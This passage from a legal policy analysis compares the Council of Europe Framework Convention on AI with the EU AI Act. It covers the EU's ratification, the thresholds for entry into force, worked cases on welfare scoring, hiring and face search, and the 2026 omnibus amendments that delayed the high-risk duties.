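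Japan, which is outside the EU, also raised concerns about the issue. In its September 2022 comments, it asked what "national defense" meant in the zero draft compared with the broader term "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate a system's intended uses at the design and development stage, since AI is generally dual-use. The Act's exclusion probably made the Commission's position firmer and easier to defend. Without it, the treaty might have kept one of the conditional clauses from December 2023, but full coverage of intelligence services would still have been unlikely.

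### Three cases

A state that joins the convention must apply it to a welfare agency that uses AI to score applicants and decide who receives a benefit, because the agency is a public authority. This is true even if the agency hires a contractor to run the system. The Council of Europe names the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses whose effects states should consider.

The Act also covers the agency. Its Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. There is an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. But Stoyanova notes that the exception does not cover systems that profile people, which a system for scoring applicants would normally do. For this agency, the treaty's scope has not narrowed since the zero draft. The main loss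 is in content, because the final convention dropped the zero draft's ban on social scoring that led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

The Act also lists recruitment systems as high-risk, so when a private employer uses AI to screen CVs, both the employer and the supplier have duties. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* reports a provisional deal of 7 May 2026 to postpone these duties, along with those for the other uses listed in Annex III, such as welfare scoring. The Council of the EU and the Parliament had both proposed 2 December 2027 as the new date, according to a news report on longform.social.

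Under the convention, the job applicant's protection depends on the country. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, as Stoyanova notes, and the EU has made its own declaration about them. A state that chose "other appropriate measures" might offer the applicant little more than a voluntary code for employers. Under the zero draft, every state would have had to give the applicant a right to human review. A treaty that followed the Act's approach to companies would have covered the employer too, so the applicant's weaker position is mainly the result of concessions made to win American and allied support.

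Finally, suppose an intelligence service runs a photograph from a protest through a face-search system to identify the people in it. If the service uses the system exclusively for national security, the Act does not apply, and states may choose whether to apply the convention. By contrast, the zero draft's allowance for national security covered only procedural rights, not the draft's ban on biometric identification by public authorities. Read literally, the draft seems to have prohibited the search altogether, which helps explain why governments wanted the text changed.

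If the police ran the same search to find a burglar, both instruments would apply. The intelligence service still has to obey human rights law, which in Europe means any interference with privacy needs a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. A protester the system wrongly identified could bring a claim on that ground. But the state would not owe that person the convention's safeguards, such as enough information about the system to contest its use.

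## What does the convention add to the AI Act now that the EU has ratified it?

The convention adds no binding duties inside the EU yet, because too few states have ratified it for it to enter into force. Once it is in force, it will mainly add general duties covering AI systems that the Act barely regulates, and a duty to report to the other parties. It could change more in countries that have no AI Act, but none of them has ratified it.

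The European Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. Its resolution attached no conditions. The Council of the EU approved the convention on 21 April, and the Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU ratified it on 15 May.

### Why the convention is not in force

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members. The convention would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if those four signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect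 until 1 April 2027.

Some websites wrongly report that the convention entered into force in 2025. For example, a later update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025 and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified. According to the Dutch database, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed.

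The EU made the threshold harder to reach by joining without its member states. Those states can no longer supply any of the three ratifications, so all three must come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

Until the convention enters into force, the EU has only a general duty under international law not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty it has ratified, and that duty would rule out very little in practice.

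### The terms on which the EU joined

Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. This rules out separate national laws to carry out the convention, but the EU could still pass stricter AI rules, which would become relevant EU law.

The EU also declared that it will use the Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. This is a real commitment because the convention let the EU choose weaker measures for companies, although the Act already bound those companies.

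Only the EU becomes a party to the convention. Parona (2025), in *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, had expected the member states to ratify it too. He imagined a national authority using the convention to ban a system that the Act allowed, and thought such conflicts might eventually lead the EU to strengthen the Act. This arrangement largely rules that out, because the duty to consider bans now falls on the EU, and a government that wanted a stricter ban would have to show that the Act permitted it.

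The Conference of the Parties will consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the convention, but it has no voting rules yet. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. If each of the 20 other signatories had one vote, the EU could outvote all of them together. It could then block any interpretation that went further than the Act. But the parties must agree the rules of procedure by consensus, and smaller countries have reason to object.

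If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside it. The governments had argued that the EU should join alone because it has exclusive competence, but this fallback assumes that the EU can authorise its members to join too. Keeping them out was therefore partly a political choice.

The decision also bars the Commission from discussing or taking any position on national security in the Conference. It describes security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", which overstates the exemption. It also omits the understanding that these activities comply with international law, which the Commission included when it explained the treaty in 2025. If another party asked whether a security service was complying, the EU's representative could not answer.

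### What would change inside the EU?

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission argued that the convention's principles were "fully consistent and aligned" with the Act's objectives and detailed requirements, and called the convention a common minimum standard. The Commission is mostly right about the subjects the two texts cover, but the texts differ in which AI systems trigger each duty. The convention, reproduced in the Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), often applies wherever AI could affect human rights, while the Act reserves most of its detailed duties for high-risk systems.

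| Subject | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies (Article 14) | A way to complain, and enough information to contest decisions where AI may significantly affect human rights | Complaints to market surveillance authorities, and explanations of certain decisions based on high-risk systems |
| Procedural safeguards (Article 15) | Effective safeguards under existing law where AI significantly affects human rights | Notice when people deal with a chatbot, and human oversight of high-risk systems |
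| Risk and impact management (Article 16) | Measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Detailed risk management for high-risk systems, and rights assessments by some users |
| Bans (Article 16) | States must assess whether bans are needed | A list of prohibited practices, which the EU must keep under review |

The convention could add protection for prospective tenants whom a landlord ranks using AI. The Act's high-risk list includes assessing creditworthiness but does not mention tenant screening, so a rejected tenant might have no right to an explanation under the Act. EU data protection law lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, but the landlord may have made the final choice. Article 14 of the convention also covers decisions "substantially informed" by AI, so it could apply here.

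The tenant probably could not enforce Article 14 directly, because it requires the parties to adopt or maintain measures but leaves the details to them. It also requires remedies only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them. But European courts interpret EU legislation in line with treaties the EU has ratified where the wording allows, so the tenant's lawyer could use the convention to argue for a generous reading of existing rights.

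Parona suggests that the convention could also help with systems that escape the Act's high-risk duties because they play only a minor part in a decision. This seems less promising, because a system that really has little influence would not "substantially inform" a decision either. The convention would help mainly where a provider had wrongly classified its own system as having little influence.

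The convention's risk management rules also cover more systems than the Act's but are less specific. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment when public authorities use high-risk systems, or when anyone uses them to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer screening CVs does not have to do this assessment, although the system's supplier must still manage risks to fundamental rights. Article 16 of the convention lets parties adjust their measures to the severity of the risk and does not say who must do the assessment.

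The convention adds almost nothing on bans, since the Act already contains a list of banned practices and a duty to review it. Parona points to clearer additions on public consultation and the integrity of democratic institutions. The consultation provision requires parties to "seek to ensure" public discussion of important questions about AI. On democratic institutions, the Commission replies that EU laws on online platforms and political advertising already protect democratic processes.

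The convention may do less for children than Members of the European Parliament expected. The summary of their vote presents it as a way to prevent manipulative design and unsafe chatbots, but Article 18 only requires parties to take "due account" of children's needs. The Act is more specific. It bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age.

The convention is also much weaker on enforcement. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The convention instead requires the EU to report on its measures within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. Those reports could be useful if the other parties press the EU about gaps such as tenant screening. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell's policy brief for the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that the convention has no clear procedure for independent monitoring,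 so a lot depends on what the Conference creates.

### What could it add outside the EU?

A country without an AI law would have to do more to comply. It would need a way for people to complain about harmful AI systems, rules on recording and sharing information about those systems, and independent oversight. Its government could use existing laws and institutions for some of this, but would have to explain to the other parties how these met the convention's requirements.

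The convention would add more in some countries than in others. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow much of the EU's single market law through the European Economic Area, so the Act may eventually give them most of what the convention requires. The convention could make more difference in the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Turkey has not signed, so a person refused a benefit there would gain nothing from the convention unless Turkey joined.

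Ukraine has signed the convention but chose the weaker of the two options for private companies, "other appropriate measures". If it ratified on those terms, someone refused a state benefit by an AI system would have the convention's safeguards, but someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system would depend on whatever measures the government chose.

The Council of Europe has also developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It could help governments that lack the EU's detailed rules and specialist authorities. But the convention's wider reach is still mostly potential. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump, and that other countries may follow its example. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

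### How the omnibus changed the Act

The EU began to loosen the Act before it ratified the convention. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). A provisional deal followed in May 2026, and the changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) confirms the postponement of the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses listed in Annex III move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. These are reasonable grounds for some delay, since companies would have struggled to show compliance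 without standards, but people affected by the systems will go without the protection until then.

The delay may also affect the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act. That article is not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected job applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

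Some systems will stay exempt from the high-risk requirements after the new date. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system before then can keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting those requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The omnibus also changed the Act's content:

- **AI literacy:** companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
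- **Safety components:** a narrower definition excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, provided that its failure would not endanger health or safety.
- **Access to documents:** bodies that protect fundamental rights must request documents under the Act through market surveillance authorities, though they keep any powers to ask companies directly under other laws.
- **New bans:** the Act now prohibits certain AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date these bans took effect.

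Therefore, not all of the changes weakened protection. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) also reports that the earlier bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models continued to apply, and that most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

### Does the convention limit such changes?

The convention sets a minimum level of protection but does not stop the EU from reducing its own protection to that level. Article 22 lets parties exceed the minimum without obliging them to keep the extra protection. Article 21 prevents anyone from reading the convention as a reason to limit existing rights, but it does not prevent the EU from amending its own laws.

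The convention's minimum requirements can be low. Article 20 requires parties only to "encourage and promote" adequate digital literacy, and the Act's new, weaker AI literacy rule still does that. The EU would probably breach the convention if it abolished every effective way to complain about AI systems that harm human rights. In cases between these two, the convention's general wording makes a breach hard to establish.

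If the convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, the EU would have obligations to the other parties for eight months before most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems applied. Data protection and discrimination law would cover part of the gap. The EU could not use the omnibus's delay to excuse the rest, because a party cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. But the other parties could do little beyond criticising the EU's report, making recommendations or seeking a friendly settlement.

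The omnibus's recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, do not mention the convention. They say the simplifications should not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve, which makes the Act itself the standard. If the EU lowered that standard, its promise on companies would weaken too, because that promise relies on the Act. The EU could also amend its declaration and switch to "other appropriate measures" for private actors without the other parties' agreement.
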